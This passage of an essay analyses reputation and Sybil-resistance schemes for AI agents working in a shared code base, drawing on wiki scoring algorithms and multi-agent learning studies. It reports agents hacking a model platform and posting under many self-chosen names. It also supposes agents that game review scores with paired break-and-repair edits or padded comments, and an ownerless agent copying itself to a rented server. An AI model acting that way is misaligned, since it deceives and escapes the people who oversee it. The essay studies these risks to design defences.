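Someone who bought the name for $3,000 and plans to steal $6,000 at once may not care about future business. A deposit of 54% would remove the immediate advantage for the agent in the example. But Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, since the agent can't use that money for anything else.

It would make sense to keep two records. One would belong to a particular version of the model, prompt and tools, and be used to predict the quality of the next change. The other would belong to the operator, who can change all three and has something to lose. In the company's own code base, the company is the operator and can refuse to create new accounts, so whitewashing is a problem mainly when it buys agents from outside. But lowering an agent's score penalizes nobody unless the supplier's contract or the agent's next task depends on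 it.

### How long agent accounts last

Many agent accounts never build up a record. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had never received a link to a description of the agent, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. Most owners who added a link later did so within a day. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description and at least one declared service.

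These figures measure how many accounts were ever used, not how long a working agent keeps its name. Moltbook's drop-out rate of 92.7% comes closer to measuring duration, though an agent that stops posting may still be running elsewhere. In Friedman and Resnick's game, faster turnover means more newcomers and so more waste. An account that disappears after a few days also has too little history for a score to predict anything.

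The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of operators. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the registered agents, partly because some platforms register agents on behalf of others. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations by September 2026 and notes that a registration is not evidence of a distinct operator. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had posted on a volunteer-run wiki under many names they chose themselves, so a bad score for any one name would have meant little.

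### Tying agents to someone who can answer for them

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual running copies (instances) of an AI system. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, but it can't show which of a user's copies caused a complaint or whether an outsider hijacked one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let someone stop a harmful agent without shutting down the others. It also predicts that some businesses will demand identifiers before dealing with an agent.

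An identifier alone doesn't give anyone a reason to behave well, so *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes linking each agent's permanent identifier to a named human owner who can be held accountable. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of link "thin" identity because it connects an action to a responsible person. "Thick" identity would identify the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals.

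Thin identity is enough for a lawsuit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after about 700 of its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The month before the suit, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy presented a bill to hold companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems. The Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service is meant to help trace agents to the people who launched them, much as domain names and security certificates help people check who is behind a website.

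Operator liability has limits because the operator may be bankrupt, dead or out of the court's reach. Even a careful operator can't foresee or watch everything an agent does. Arbel and colleagues compare a legal system that punishes only operators to one that holds Wal-Mart, but not the employee, liable for the employee's murderous rampage.

Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable people own, which the law would first have to create. It would hold property and act only through a digital certificate, and changes of ownership would take effect only after public registration. Registration would deal with the problem of the sold agent, since customers could see that the old record belonged to a different owner. Arbel and colleagues also expect the agents in charge to share the certificate only with agents that have the same goals, because the A-corp could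 lose its money and computing power if they made a mistake. They predict that, over time, badly organised A-corps would fail and the rest would behave like single agents.

Lopez worries about agents with no owner. He imagines one called Lucy that controls its own money and has copied itself to a rented server. He says nobody has documented such a system, though current technology would allow it. He proposes a credit system for AI to address this.

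*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes how AI agents might get credit. Agents usually start with no assets to borrow against, so they would put up their reputation as collateral, and a default would damage it. The system would keep lasting records of misconduct and separate reputations for different tasks, such as code review and creative writing.

But a lasting record restrains Lucy only if Lucy can't take a new name. If it can, lenders will have to treat every unknown agent as a possible defaulter, and honest new agents will face small loans, high interest or refusals. Credit records can make a good name valuable, but lenders also need an owner, a deposit or some other barrier to stop defaulters from starting again under a new name.

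### Vouching, and objections to fixed identities

Open-source projects have begun to rely on people instead. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026 to deal with a flood of worthless AI-generated contributions. Willison (2026) explains in *Vouch* that a project can refuse contributions from anyone whom no existing contributor has vouched for. Contributors can also "denounce" very bad users, which blocks them. Vouch doesn't score anyone's work, but it restores some of the difficulty of starting over under a new name, since a whitewasher has to win over a person again.

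Some critics feared that vouching would shut new contributors out of Ghostty. According to nnewstech's *Ghostty Creator Introduces "Vouch" A Reputation System to Combat Low-Quality AI Contributions* (2026), Hashimoto replied that newcomers can start by introducing themselves or discussing a proposal, and that a vouch mainly gives them permission to submit changes. This reduces the burden on honest beginners, but a language model can also write a friendly introduction, so vouching protects the project less if strangers can get a vouch easily.

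The company could admit new agents by giving them small tasks and having an engineer review every change. The dues would then be the engineer's time and the agent's slow start, and the company would get useful evidence in return. The veterans in Friedman and Resnick's game get no such evidence from exploiting newcomers.

Vouching can also concentrate power. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can combine their lists, so a contributor accepted by one doesn't have to start again at the next. rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes an index that turns the lists into a single score for each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects use the index to approve contributors automatically. A few well-known maintainers could then decide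 who may contribute to projects they have never seen.

Hashimoto leaves each project to decide whom to trust and says he is "not the value police for the world". That is a good answer while projects make their own choices, but a weaker one if most of them import the same index. Friedman and Resnick foresaw a similar problem with their certificates, because only a single intermediary can guarantee one name per person. They suggested auctioning the intermediary's job on terms that set the fee and require regular audits.

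Fixed identities also threaten privacy. If someone's agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a law firm and a political forum, anyone who combines the records can learn a lot about that person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Friedman and Resnick note that support forums for people with AIDS couldn't function without some anonymity.

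In *Online Masquerade*, Véliz explores how pseudonyms could protect people who speak freely while still holding wrongdoers to account. Friedman and Resnick's certificates do this by giving each person a separate permanent name in each community. The narrower the community, the harder it is to combine someone's records, but a bad reputation also follows them to fewer places.

Because of the blind signature, not even the intermediary can connect a certificate to its holder, so a court can't use the certificate to find a harmful agent's operator, though a community can still exclude that operator. Exclusion may be enough for an agent that posts bad edits on a wiki. If an agent handles customers' money, someone probably has to keep a record of who the operator is and disclose it only under strict rules.

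## Raising a score without useful work

Extra accounts can build a good record for their owner as well as hide a bad one, because a content-driven score depends on what other accounts do with an edit, even if the same person owns them. Chatterjee and colleagues describe three such Sybil attacks on their basic score, which credits an author with the number of words by which an edit moved the page towards a later version, multiplied by the later editor's weight.

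### Three attacks on a wiki

In the delete-and-restore attack, a sock puppet blanks a page and the main account restores the text. Suppose the page has 1,000 words and an honest editor then adds 10. The honest editor's version is 1,010 words away from the blank page and 10 from the restored one, so the quality ratio of the restoration is (1,010 − 10)/1,000 = 1, the highest possible. If that editor has a reputation of 1,000 and the constant c is 1, the main account gains about 6,900 points, the same as it would for writing 1,000 new words that the editor kept.

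Someone can raise an account's score by blanking a page with a second account, called a sock puppet, and restoring the page with the main one. If one account did both, the loss for blanking the page would normally offset the gain for restoring it. The sock puppet takes that loss instead, and a new sock puppet loses nothing because its score is already zero and can't fall further. If administrators ban it, its owner can register another.

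Administrators may notice an account that does little except restore blanked pages. In the add-and-restore attack, the sock puppet inserts a paragraph of nonsense or spam and the main account removes it. This is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary maintenance. A supplier with two agents could do the same in a code base by having one break a function and the other repair it.

In the fake-followers attack, the main account adds any text, plausible or not, and sock puppets then make small edits that leave it in place, so the attack doesn't need an honest editor. Suppose the text is 500 words long and the score depends on the next nine versions. A new account has a weight of 0.095, so each sock puppet gives the main account 48 points, and nine of them give it about 430. The main account can then judge the sock puppets' edits with a weight of about 6. If an honest editor deletes the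 500 words after the ninth version, the main account loses no points.

### A cap on gains

Chatterjee and colleagues' first repair, Reputation-cap, leaves losses as they were but limits gains. The score compares an edit with an earlier version and a later one, and a gain can't lift the author above the author of either:

new score = max(old score, min(earlier author's score, judge's score, old score + gain))

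Suppose the main account has 40 points when it restores the blanked page. The sock puppet that wrote the blank version has 0 points, so the main account stays at 40. If the earlier author had 300 points and the judge had 1,000, an honest edit worth 415 points would raise its author's score from 40 to 300.

The theorem about this rule uses a definition of useful work that depends on a threshold r, which can be any number of points. A version of the page is useful at that threshold if it is closer to some later version than some earlier version was. The later version's author must have at least r points when saving it, and the earlier version's author must have at least r points either then or when saving the earlier version. One such pair of authors is enough, even if other respected authors disagree.

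The no-free-increase theorem states that if every account in a group is below r at some moment, and the group produces only useless versions from then on, no account in the group will ever rise above r, however many sock puppets the group contains. An account can gain only when a later author saves a version. If either reference author has r points or fewer, the cap prevents the account from passing r. If both have more than r, the account gains nothing, because the group's versions are useless by assumption and the comparison can't be favourable.

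Chatterjee and colleagues say that the theorem rules out attacks like the three above, but delete-and-restore can still raise an account's score. Their algorithm compares each edit with several earlier versions, so that honest authors can serve as references even when a newcomer edited last. Suppose an author with 500 points left the page at 900 words, and someone else extended it to 1,000 before the sock puppet blanked it. When the main account restores the page, the result is 100 words closer to the honest editor's next version than the 900-word page was. The restoration therefore counts as useful, and the main account's score can rise from 40 to 500.

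The owner of two accounts can create useful work by damaging a page with one and restoring it with the other, because the definition of useful work doesn't depend on who did the damage. This doesn't contradict the theorem, and restoring a damaged page is useful in the ordinary sense too.

The theorem also limits only the highest score in the group, not the number of accounts that reach it. Suppose one account has earned 500 points honestly. It edits a page, a sock puppet adds a sentence, and the first account edits again without removing the sentence. Both reference versions belong to an author with 500 points, so the sock puppet's score can rise towards 500. The owner can repeat this with a thousand accounts. If the company gave each account with 500 points a vote or a share of the tasks, the owner could use one honest record to collect a thousand votes or shares.

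### Starting from zero

If everyone in a new community starts with no reputation, the cap prevents anyone from ever gaining any. Chatterjee and colleagues think Reputation-cap suits a mature wiki, where many authors near the maximum can raise others' scores, but that a new wiki needs a different method.

The second version of the algorithm adds a waiting period, T, during which the cap applies to each edit. The algorithm then lifts the cap unless a comparison with a later version has counted against the edit, or edits arrived so quickly that they filled the comparison window before T ended. Without the second condition, an attacker could put a run of sock-puppet edits before each of its own and push the honest versions out of the window.

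After this change, the theorem holds only under the added assumption that authors with at least r points edit or check every article at least once in any interval of length T and keep their r points for at least that long afterwards. A useless edit that has outlasted the waiting period then lies between two such visits, and comparing the versions from those visits should have counted against it.

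Chatterjee and colleagues consider intervals of a few days at most and think Wikipedia meets the assumption. The assumption seems doubtful for obscure pages, since the French Wikipedia that Adler and de Alfaro studied had only about nine versions per article over its whole history. However, people can check a page without editing it.

Two accounts can raise each other's scores on a single neglected page. Suppose the waiting period is one day and two new accounts alternate, with one edit every two days. Each adds 100 words and keeps everything the other wrote. The second edit gives the first account about 10 points. The first account's judgement now carries a weight of 2.4, so the third edit gives the second account about 236 points. By the fourth edit, both have more than 200. The attack takes a week and produces text that nobody will read. In a code base, old files that no other agent opens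 would offer many places for it.

### Splitting an edit into pieces

A good scoring rule should also give contributors no reason to disguise what they are doing. Chatterjee and colleagues call a rule truthful if an author can't gain by splitting an edit into several steps or spreading it over several accounts.

The first two repairs fail this test because they can measure an edit's size against the version just before it but its quality against an older version. Suppose A adds 100 good words, deletes 90 of them and puts the 90 back. All three versions are better than the page before A started, so A gets credit for 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 words. A loses 90 words of credit when the algorithm compares the deletion with A's own first version, but still has 190 for 100 words of work. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a zig-zag attack.

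They prevent it by giving credit only for the comparison with the previous version. The same three steps then earn 100 − 90 + 90 = 100, which is what A would have earned in one step. In general, each intermediate version's distance to the judge's version is added once and subtracted once, so only the distances from the first and last versions to the judge's remain.

This cap creates a different problem, called denial of reputation. If the cap depends on the reputation of the previous version's author, a hostile account with no reputation can make a trivial edit just before every good one. The author of the good edit then gains nothing while the cap applies.

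The final version, Local-global, again accepts older versions of a page as references, so a single trivial edit no longer blocks the credit. It calculates the quality ratio against both the previous version and the older one and uses the smaller ratio. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this as only a partial remedy for denial of reputation. The gap for restored pages also remains, since both ratios are 1 in the example above and the main account still reaches 500.

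Truthfulness holds except that an author can gain by splitting an edit right after a respected author makes a bad one. Chatterjee and colleagues expect this to be rare and hard to exploit, because scores are secret and an attacker wouldn't know whether a respected author made the bad edit. But anyone with the edit history and the formula can calculate the scores, and an agent in a code base may well have both.

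### The test on French Wikipedia

Chatterjee and colleagues checked whether the repairs made the scores less accurate, using 100,000 French articles up to March 2008. As in the 2007 tests, they measured how well a low score predicted that later editors would almost entirely undo an edit.

| Algorithm | Low-score edits that were short-lived | Short-lived edits that came from low scores |
|---|---|---|
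| Adler and de Alfaro's score | 31.7% | 93.1% |
| Basic | 30.5% | 93.2% |
| Cap with waiting period | 31.7% | 92.9% |
| Previous version only | 29.8% | 93.4% |
| Local-global | 31.5% | 93.1% |

The repairs cost almost nothing in accuracy. The right-hand column is high partly because the low scorers include anonymous users.

Two of the reported figures are puzzling. The sample had 56 million revisions, or 562 per article, so either these pages were exceptionally busy or the count is wrong. With a waiting period of one day, only 0.07% of revisions failed the check that removes the cap. If editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, as Chatterjee and colleagues say to justify the waiting period, far more revisions should have failed.

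Like the 2007 tests, this one used finished edit histories, so it couldn't measure resistance to attack. Chatterjee and colleagues hadn't yet tried the algorithms on a large live wiki, and they write that only such a trial would show how the algorithms affect users.

### Why no neutral ranking resists sock puppets

A more general result concerns scores that systems calculate from ratings. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that such a score can't resist Sybil attacks if it treats all accounts alike. The result rests on these assumptions:

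- The data are a fixed network of accounts and the ratings between them. The score uses no dates, and no information about the work itself.
- The score is symmetric, meaning that if the accounts swap names, their scores move with the names and nothing else changes.
- The score is not trivial, meaning that it doesn't give every account the same value in every network.
- An attacker can create accounts freely and choose every rating they give, but can't change the ratings that other people's accounts give.
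- An attack succeeds if any of the attacker's accounts catches up with an account that used to rank above the attacker.

*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008), a Harvard thesis, sketches the proof. The attacker builds a copy of the entire network out of sock puppets, with the attacker's own account joining the two halves. The two halves are mirror images, so a symmetric score must give every account the same value as its copy. The attacker's copy of the top-ranked account therefore ties with the original.

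In the earlier EigenTrust example, three agents reviewed one another's code and scored 0.41 (A), 0.32 (B) and 0.27 (C) without pre-trusted participants. C can raise its rank by creating copies of A and B, giving them the same ratings as the originals, and dividing its own trust equally between the originals and the copies. C still scores 0.27, but A shares its 0.41 with its copy and drops to 0.21, so C moves from last place to first. Together, C and the two copies hold 64% of the trust.

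Such an attack needs only one extra account to defeat any symmetric score if the attacker can also divide the trust it receives among its accounts (Loiseau, 2016, *Network Economics*, lecture slides). In one of Tang's examples, an account nearly doubles its PageRank, from 0.21 to 0.41, by adding one sock puppet and removing its links to everyone else.

Tang's definition of a symmetric score, one that is the same from everyone's point of view, is too broad. It includes EigenTrust with pre-trusted participants, which gives each account a single score. The theorem doesn't apply to this version of EigenTrust, which doesn't treat accounts alike.

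The theorem also helps explain Chatterjee and colleagues' difficulty with new communities. Reputation-cap treats everyone alike and starts everyone at zero, so it produces the trivial score that the theorem allows. Their second version avoids this by using dates and the text itself, and by assuming that respected authors visit every page.

### Scores that start from someone trusted

Cheng and Friedman also describe scores that can resist Sybil attacks because they start from a particular account. One is based on maximum flow. It treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust. An account's score is the most that could flow to it from the starting account through all the pipes together.

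Suppose the company starts from one of its engineers, who gives A 10 units and B 6. A gives 1 unit to D, and nobody else rates D, so D's score is 1. D can create a thousand accounts and rate them as highly as it likes, but everything that reaches them has to pass through the pipe from A to D, so none can score more than 1. In a similar situation, EigenTrust without pre-trusted participants gave D and its partner all the trust.

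This guarantee applies to an agent's score but not to its rank. Suppose the engineer gives A and B one unit each, and A gives B another. B scores 2 and A scores 1. If A withdraws its rating of B, B's score falls to 1 and the two tie for first place.

Tang compares several scores of this kind, including one that Sheldon and Hopcroft proposed in 2007. It is based on an imaginary reader who starts at a trusted account, follows ratings at random and occasionally jumps back to the start. EigenTrust in effect measures how much time such a reader spends at each account, so a closed group can raise its scores by keeping the reader there. Sheldon and Hopcroft's score measures the chance that the reader reaches an account before jumping back. An attacker can't improve its own chance by adding sock puppets that the reader can reach only through the attacker. It can still lower other accounts' scores,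 but it can't overtake an account whose score is at least twice its own.

The simplest score counts the steps from the starting account and gives 1 for one step, ½ for two and so on. An attacker can't raise its score or rank by adding accounts beyond it, because they don't shorten the path to it and any account whose shortest path runs through the attacker already ranks lower. But an agent whose work the engineer approved once gets the same score as one whose work the engineer approved a hundred times. Tang finds this trade-off across the methods he compares, as the hardest to manipulate use the least information.

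Limiting each account's score doesn't limit what a group of accounts can collect. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) adds up the scores of all the attacker's accounts and compares the total with the score the attacker would have as a single account. Under maximum flow, D's thousand accounts can each score 1, so the total is 1,000 instead of 1. If each account with a score of 1 can request a task or an hour of another agent's time, the attack works even though no account scores more than 1.

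Stannat and colleagues use their definitions to dispute an earlier result by Seuken and Parkes, who concluded that attackers can exploit even scores from one agent's point of view without limit if those scores meet three reasonable conditions. One condition is that the scores reward every contribution. Stannat and colleagues object that the proof doesn't properly count the work an attacker has to do for honest agents first. They accept some profit from an attack and aim only to ensure that anyone who wants unlimited benefits also has to contribute without limit.

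Other researchers also conclude that a reputation system can't have every desirable property. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls fully personalised scores a necessary condition for resisting Sybil attacks. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be generalizable, trustless and resistant to Sybil attacks at once. The company can most easily give up trustlessness, because it already has engineers it trusts.

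### When plausible work costs almost nothing

The no-free-increase theorem doesn't show that useful work takes effort. Chatterjee and colleagues argue for that separately by comparing useful edits with random ones, but an attacker with a language model can produce much better edits than random ones.

An agent could raise its score by adding explanatory comments to functions that don't need them. The next agent has no reason to delete the comments, so the edit gets a quality ratio of 1 and counts as useful. A person could do the same but would probably tire of it.

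Volume can also make up for poor quality. Suppose every edit is 100 words long, and judges either keep it or revert it completely. If the chance of keeping it is p, the author gains an average of 100 × (2p − 1) words of credit. The table compares a careful contributor with an agent that submits whatever looks plausible:

| | Edits per day | Kept | Average credit per edit | Credit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
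| Careful contributor | 10 | 95% | 90 words | 900 words |
| Prolific agent | 200 | 60% | 20 words | 4,000 words |

If the judges have equal weight, the prolific agent gains more than four times as much, and its colleagues have to revert 80 bad edits a day. A human working that carelessly would still need hours to write 20,000 words.

An agent can raise its score further by predicting what its judges will approve. It could write twenty versions of a change and submit the one that another model predicts the reviewers are most likely to keep, much as the Community Writer does with its notes. Sometimes this is harmless or even good, since predicting what a skilled engineer would keep is close to knowing what good code looks like. But reviewers may also keep bad code if its faults are in places they don't check or are of a kind they all miss. If every reviewer runs on the same model, the agent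 can use that model to find out in advance which faults they will miss.

Software can also maintain many accounts for months more easily than a person can. A person who runs fifty accounts has to do the tedious work of remembering what each one has said, keeping their writing styles apart and logging in for months before the accounts are worth anything. The waiting period in Chatterjee and colleagues' second version would have been a burden for people, though it was never intended as one.

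The mathematics doesn't depend on whether the accounts belong to people or software, but some of its assumptions do:

| Result | What it still guarantees | What cheap AI work changes |
|---|---|---|
| No free increase | Useless edits can't raise a group's highest score | Edits that count as useful are easy to produce |
| No free increase with a waiting period | The same, if respected authors check every page in time | More pages and edits to check, and attackers who can wait |
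| Truthfulness | Splitting an edit earns nothing extra, with one exception in the final version | Very little |
| No symmetric score resists Sybil attacks | Some attack exists against every neutral ranking | Large fake networks are easier to build and maintain |
| Maximum flow | No account scores more than honest accounts let through | Honest accounts may approve far more plausible but worthless work |

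Maximum flow may look safer than it is. D's accounts couldn't score more than 1 because A had given D only one unit of trust. If D submits a hundred plausible changes and careless colleagues approve them all, D gains much more trust without any fake ratings, which raises that limit.

### Defences that don't rely on effort

Starting from trusted accounts works equally well whether an attacker has ten accounts or a million. Tang objects that an open network has no clear source of trusted accounts, but the company can use its engineers. Each engineer's ratings produce a different ranking, though, so the company has to decide whose to use or how to combine them. It also has to stop trusted reviewers from approving work just because it looks reasonable.

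Rate limits reduce the credit an agent can gain through volume. If both contributors in the example could make only ten edits a day, the careful one would gain 900 words of credit and the prolific agent 200. The limit has to apply to each owner rather than each account, since an owner could otherwise use twenty accounts to make 200 edits a day. It also holds back an agent that could make 200 good changes a day. The company could avoid this by raising the limit for agents with good records, but that would give owners more reason to fake a high score.

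Delayed credit helps only if something can expose a bad change during the delay. Suppose a faulty function has a 2% chance each day of causing a visible failure. The chance that someone has noticed is 45% after 30 days and 84% after 90. If no other code calls the function, the chance stays at zero however long the company waits. The delay also applies to honest agents, and the supplier may have replaced the model before the credit arrives.

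Random audits can catch worthless changes that no one would otherwise have examined. Suppose an engineer checks a random 2% of changes and can recognise a worthless one. If an undetected worthless change earns one point, the penalty for a detected one must exceed 49 points for an agent to lose points on average, because at 49 the expected gain and loss are equal (0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49). A new account doesn't have 49 points to lose, so the company would need to hold back a new agent's credit, audit the agent more often or charge the penalty to its supplier.

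Audits work best alongside a rate limit, because an agent that can flood the code base with changes can make its own detection less likely. Twenty checks a day cover 2% of 1,000 changes but only 0.2% of 10,000, which raises the break-even penalty from 49 points to 499.

When an engineer finds a repair during an audit, they should also check who caused the fault. The repair may be good work even if another agent from the same supplier broke the function an hour earlier, and only the history will show who broke it.

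## What agents do once the score matters to them

A contributor's wish for a higher score can lead to better work as well as to the abuses that audits and rate limits are meant to prevent. A seller who wants to keep a good record has a reason to send what the buyer paid for. If an agent gets larger tasks when its changes last, it has a reason to test them before submitting them, or its supplier has a reason to build it that way.

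### What a good record is worth to people

Sellers with long records on eBay may get better prices because they also write clearer listings. To isolate the effect of the record, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (*The value of reputation on eBay*, 2006) had an established dealer in vintage postcards sell matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under new names that he also ran. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

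On a $20 lot, that comes to $1.62. A dealer who sells 1,000 such lots a year earns an extra $1,620, which they would lose if they cheated and started again under a new name. This incentive is real but modest, and a single large theft could be worth more.

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new seller names with and without negative ratings. One or two negative ratings had no effect on prices, even though the new names had few positive ones, so a newcomer had little to lose from a complaint or two. Both experiments measured how buyers responded to a seller's record, so they show that sellers had an incentive to behave well but not that they behaved better because of it.

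Wikipedia editors thank one another with "barnstars", informal awards that carry no pay. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave barnstars to randomly chosen editors among the most productive 1%. These editors were then 60% more productive than the control group and six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other editors.

The extra work probably doesn't explain all of those further awards. If editors received barnstars in proportion to their work, 60% more work should have brought about 60% more barnstars. Other editors may have noticed the first award and added their own, much as an early upvote attracts more upvotes. An award given at random made people work harder, but it also made them look better than equally good colleagues. The experiment included only very committed editors, so we can learn little from it about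 casual ones.

Badges on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, have a more limited effect. The site gives its Civic Duty badge to members who have voted 300 times. In 2013, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues found that members voted more as they approached a badge like this and less once they had it. If the company promoted agents after their 300th review, it might get the same burst of reviews and would have to check whether the last fifty were as careful as the first fifty.

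### People and trained agents in the same game

Researchers who want a program to care about its reputation have to decide where the motive comes from, because a program doesn't enjoy awards such as barnstars. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) put the motive into the agents' reward. They used Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. A player can also give up 4 points to fine another player 40.

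The researchers compared 120 people with 120 trained agents, all in groups of five. In one condition, players could tell one another apart and see who had cleaned. In the other, they were largely indistinguishable. The agents' reward was

game reward − α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is the amount of pollution the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0, and β from between 0.16 and 0.20. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, an agent that cleans 4 units less than average loses 10.8 points, or almost 11 apples. An agent that cleans 4 units more than average loses only 0.72. The formula mainly penalises falling behind, with a small deduction for letting others take advantage.

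Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when players could identify one another. Both also took turns cleaning the river instead of each looking after one stretch, and groups that took turns more consistently collected more apples. The turn-taking is interesting because the formula rewards keeping up with the others but includes nothing about taking turns.

The agents cared about their reputation because the researchers had made it part of their reward, so the study doesn't show that software comes to care about its standing unprompted. Their "reputation" was the amount they had cleaned. Work on a code base has no agreed equivalent, so somebody would have to choose what to measure.

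### When agents ignore the score

Publishing reputations without changing the reward may have very little effect. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) had ten Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point, and its partner gained b points. A central observer assigned reputations by Stern Judging, a norm under which agents earn a good reputation by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones.

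When b was 5, models in which agents copy their more successful neighbours predicted about 70% cooperation. The Q-learners cooperated so little that it hardly mattered how good the norm was. Even when b was 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

The norm can sustain cooperation once most agents consider reputations, but it can't get agents to start cooperating. If everyone else always defects, an agent that gives up 1 point for a good reputation gets nothing back, because nobody acts on it. Early in training, agents behave almost at random, so reputations mean little and defection looks like the better choice.

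The information available to the agents may also have mattered. Q-learning values an action by its immediate payoff plus the estimated value of the situation that follows. Anastassacos and colleagues define that situation by the partner's reputation. The next partner's reputation doesn't depend on what the agent has just done, so it is unclear how the estimate could include the later benefits of the agent's own good reputation.

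The 500 Q-learners that came to cooperate in Chiva Gil's simulation could also see their own reputations. Chiva Gil reports that both the information agents receive and the way they learn are crucial. Agents that discriminated by reputation at first competed with agents that always defected, but once there were enough discriminating agents, the whole population quickly shifted to cooperation. This shift took fewer discriminating agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

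Chiva Gil's system broadcasts reputations and lets each agent decide whether to use them, much as a company might post a score beside each agent's name. But posting the score would give an agent no reason to behave differently if nothing it wants depends on how its colleagues treat it.

Anastassacos and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to include some agents with fixed strategies that steer the others towards cooperation. The other is an extra reward for strategies that would do well against themselves:

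total reward = α × actual payoff + (1 − α) × payoff against a copy of itself

Leaving reputations aside, if b is 5 and α is 0.5, two cooperating copies would earn 4 points each and two defecting copies would earn nothing.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 | 0 |

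Cooperation now earns a higher reward whatever the partner does. The two remedies together stabilised cooperation even when the agents assigned the reputations themselves. But in this example the extra reward would work without any reputations, so the result may be partly due to the changed reward rather than the score.

### Agents that learn the standard too

In most of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance what counts as good conduct. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes COOPER, a method in which agents learn that standard along with their behaviour. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1. It first adjusts these opinions after hearing its neighbours' opinions, then chooses an action, then revises its opinion of the partner it has just met. Training adjusts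 all three steps to increase the agent's payoff.

The main tests used a game in which one agent can give up 0.3 so that another gains 0.5. In one test, a single COOPER agent joined a group of agents that gave only to partners whose reputation exceeded 0.5. Each gift raised the giver's reputation with the recipient by 0.25. Without gossip, a newcomer that starts at 0 needs three gifts to pass the threshold, losing 0.9. Each later exchange of gifts earns it 0.2, so it recovers this loss after five exchanges. The COOPER agent learned to build up its reputation this way. As its partners began to give in return, their reputations rose too, and they started giving to one another.

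In another test, the group included two agents that cooperated with everyone, regardless of reputation. The COOPER agent gave these two slightly less than it gave the others, but still enough to protect its own reputation. It gave the most to agents whose own generosity was conditional.

Populations of only COOPER agents also learned to cooperate, while ordinary learning agents ended up defecting. The improvement was moderate in a more complex coin-collecting game. Cooperation fell considerably when Song and colleagues removed gossip, and it never developed when they removed each agent's judgement of its own encounters.

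Agents in a fully connected group developed a strange standard in which they tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and cooperate with those they had previously defected against. Agents could also differ on whether an opinion of 0.7 meant approval. A standard that agents work out for themselves might therefore keep them cooperating without helping the company's engineers identify which agents do good work.

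COOPER trains agents on the game's rewards and also pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions, although Song and colleagues describe it as learning entirely from the rewards. The pull towards the average helps a shared standard form but makes the agents less independent as judges.

COOPER avoids a problem with LR2, an earlier method that builds reputation into the reward:

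total reward = (0.5 + 0.5 × reputation) × payoff

An agent that gives up 0.1 to help a partner and gets nothing back receives a reward of −0.1 if its reputation is 1, −0.05 if it is 0, and zero if it is −1. A higher reputation also increases gains, but early in training, partners often fail to reciprocate. In these cases the formula, which was meant to encourage cooperation, discourages it by making agents with the best reputations lose the most when they help.

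### Language models that read one another's records

All the learning agents described so far were trained on an explicit reward. A language-model agent can respond to a reputation without further training because it can read the record and reason about it.

RepuNet, a 2025 system, lets language-model agents form opinions of one another from their own dealings and from gossip, then choose whom to deal with again. Cooperation lasted longer with the system than without it, and exploitative agents became isolated. The agents preferred to pass on praise rather than criticism, so their gossip would spread good reputations faster than bad ones. Moltbook's voters behaved similarly, almost never downvoting.

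In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents decided how much to give to partners whose earlier behaviour they could see. The agents with the most resources at the end of each generation survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, while groups running on GPT-4o did not. Selecting successful agents changed how the population behaved, without retraining the models. The models are old now, but the design is still relevant because a company that copies its top-scoring agents would do something similar.

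### Doing what the score counts

A contributor who wants a higher score can do whatever earns points, even when other work would help more. Stack Overflow gives the author of an answer 10 points for each upvote and 15 if the person who asked accepts it. A member with a free hour could write a careful answer to an obscure question, which may save somebody a week of work but might get only two upvotes and an acceptance, for 35 points. Six quick answers to common beginners' questions in the same hour, with three upvotes each, would earn 180.

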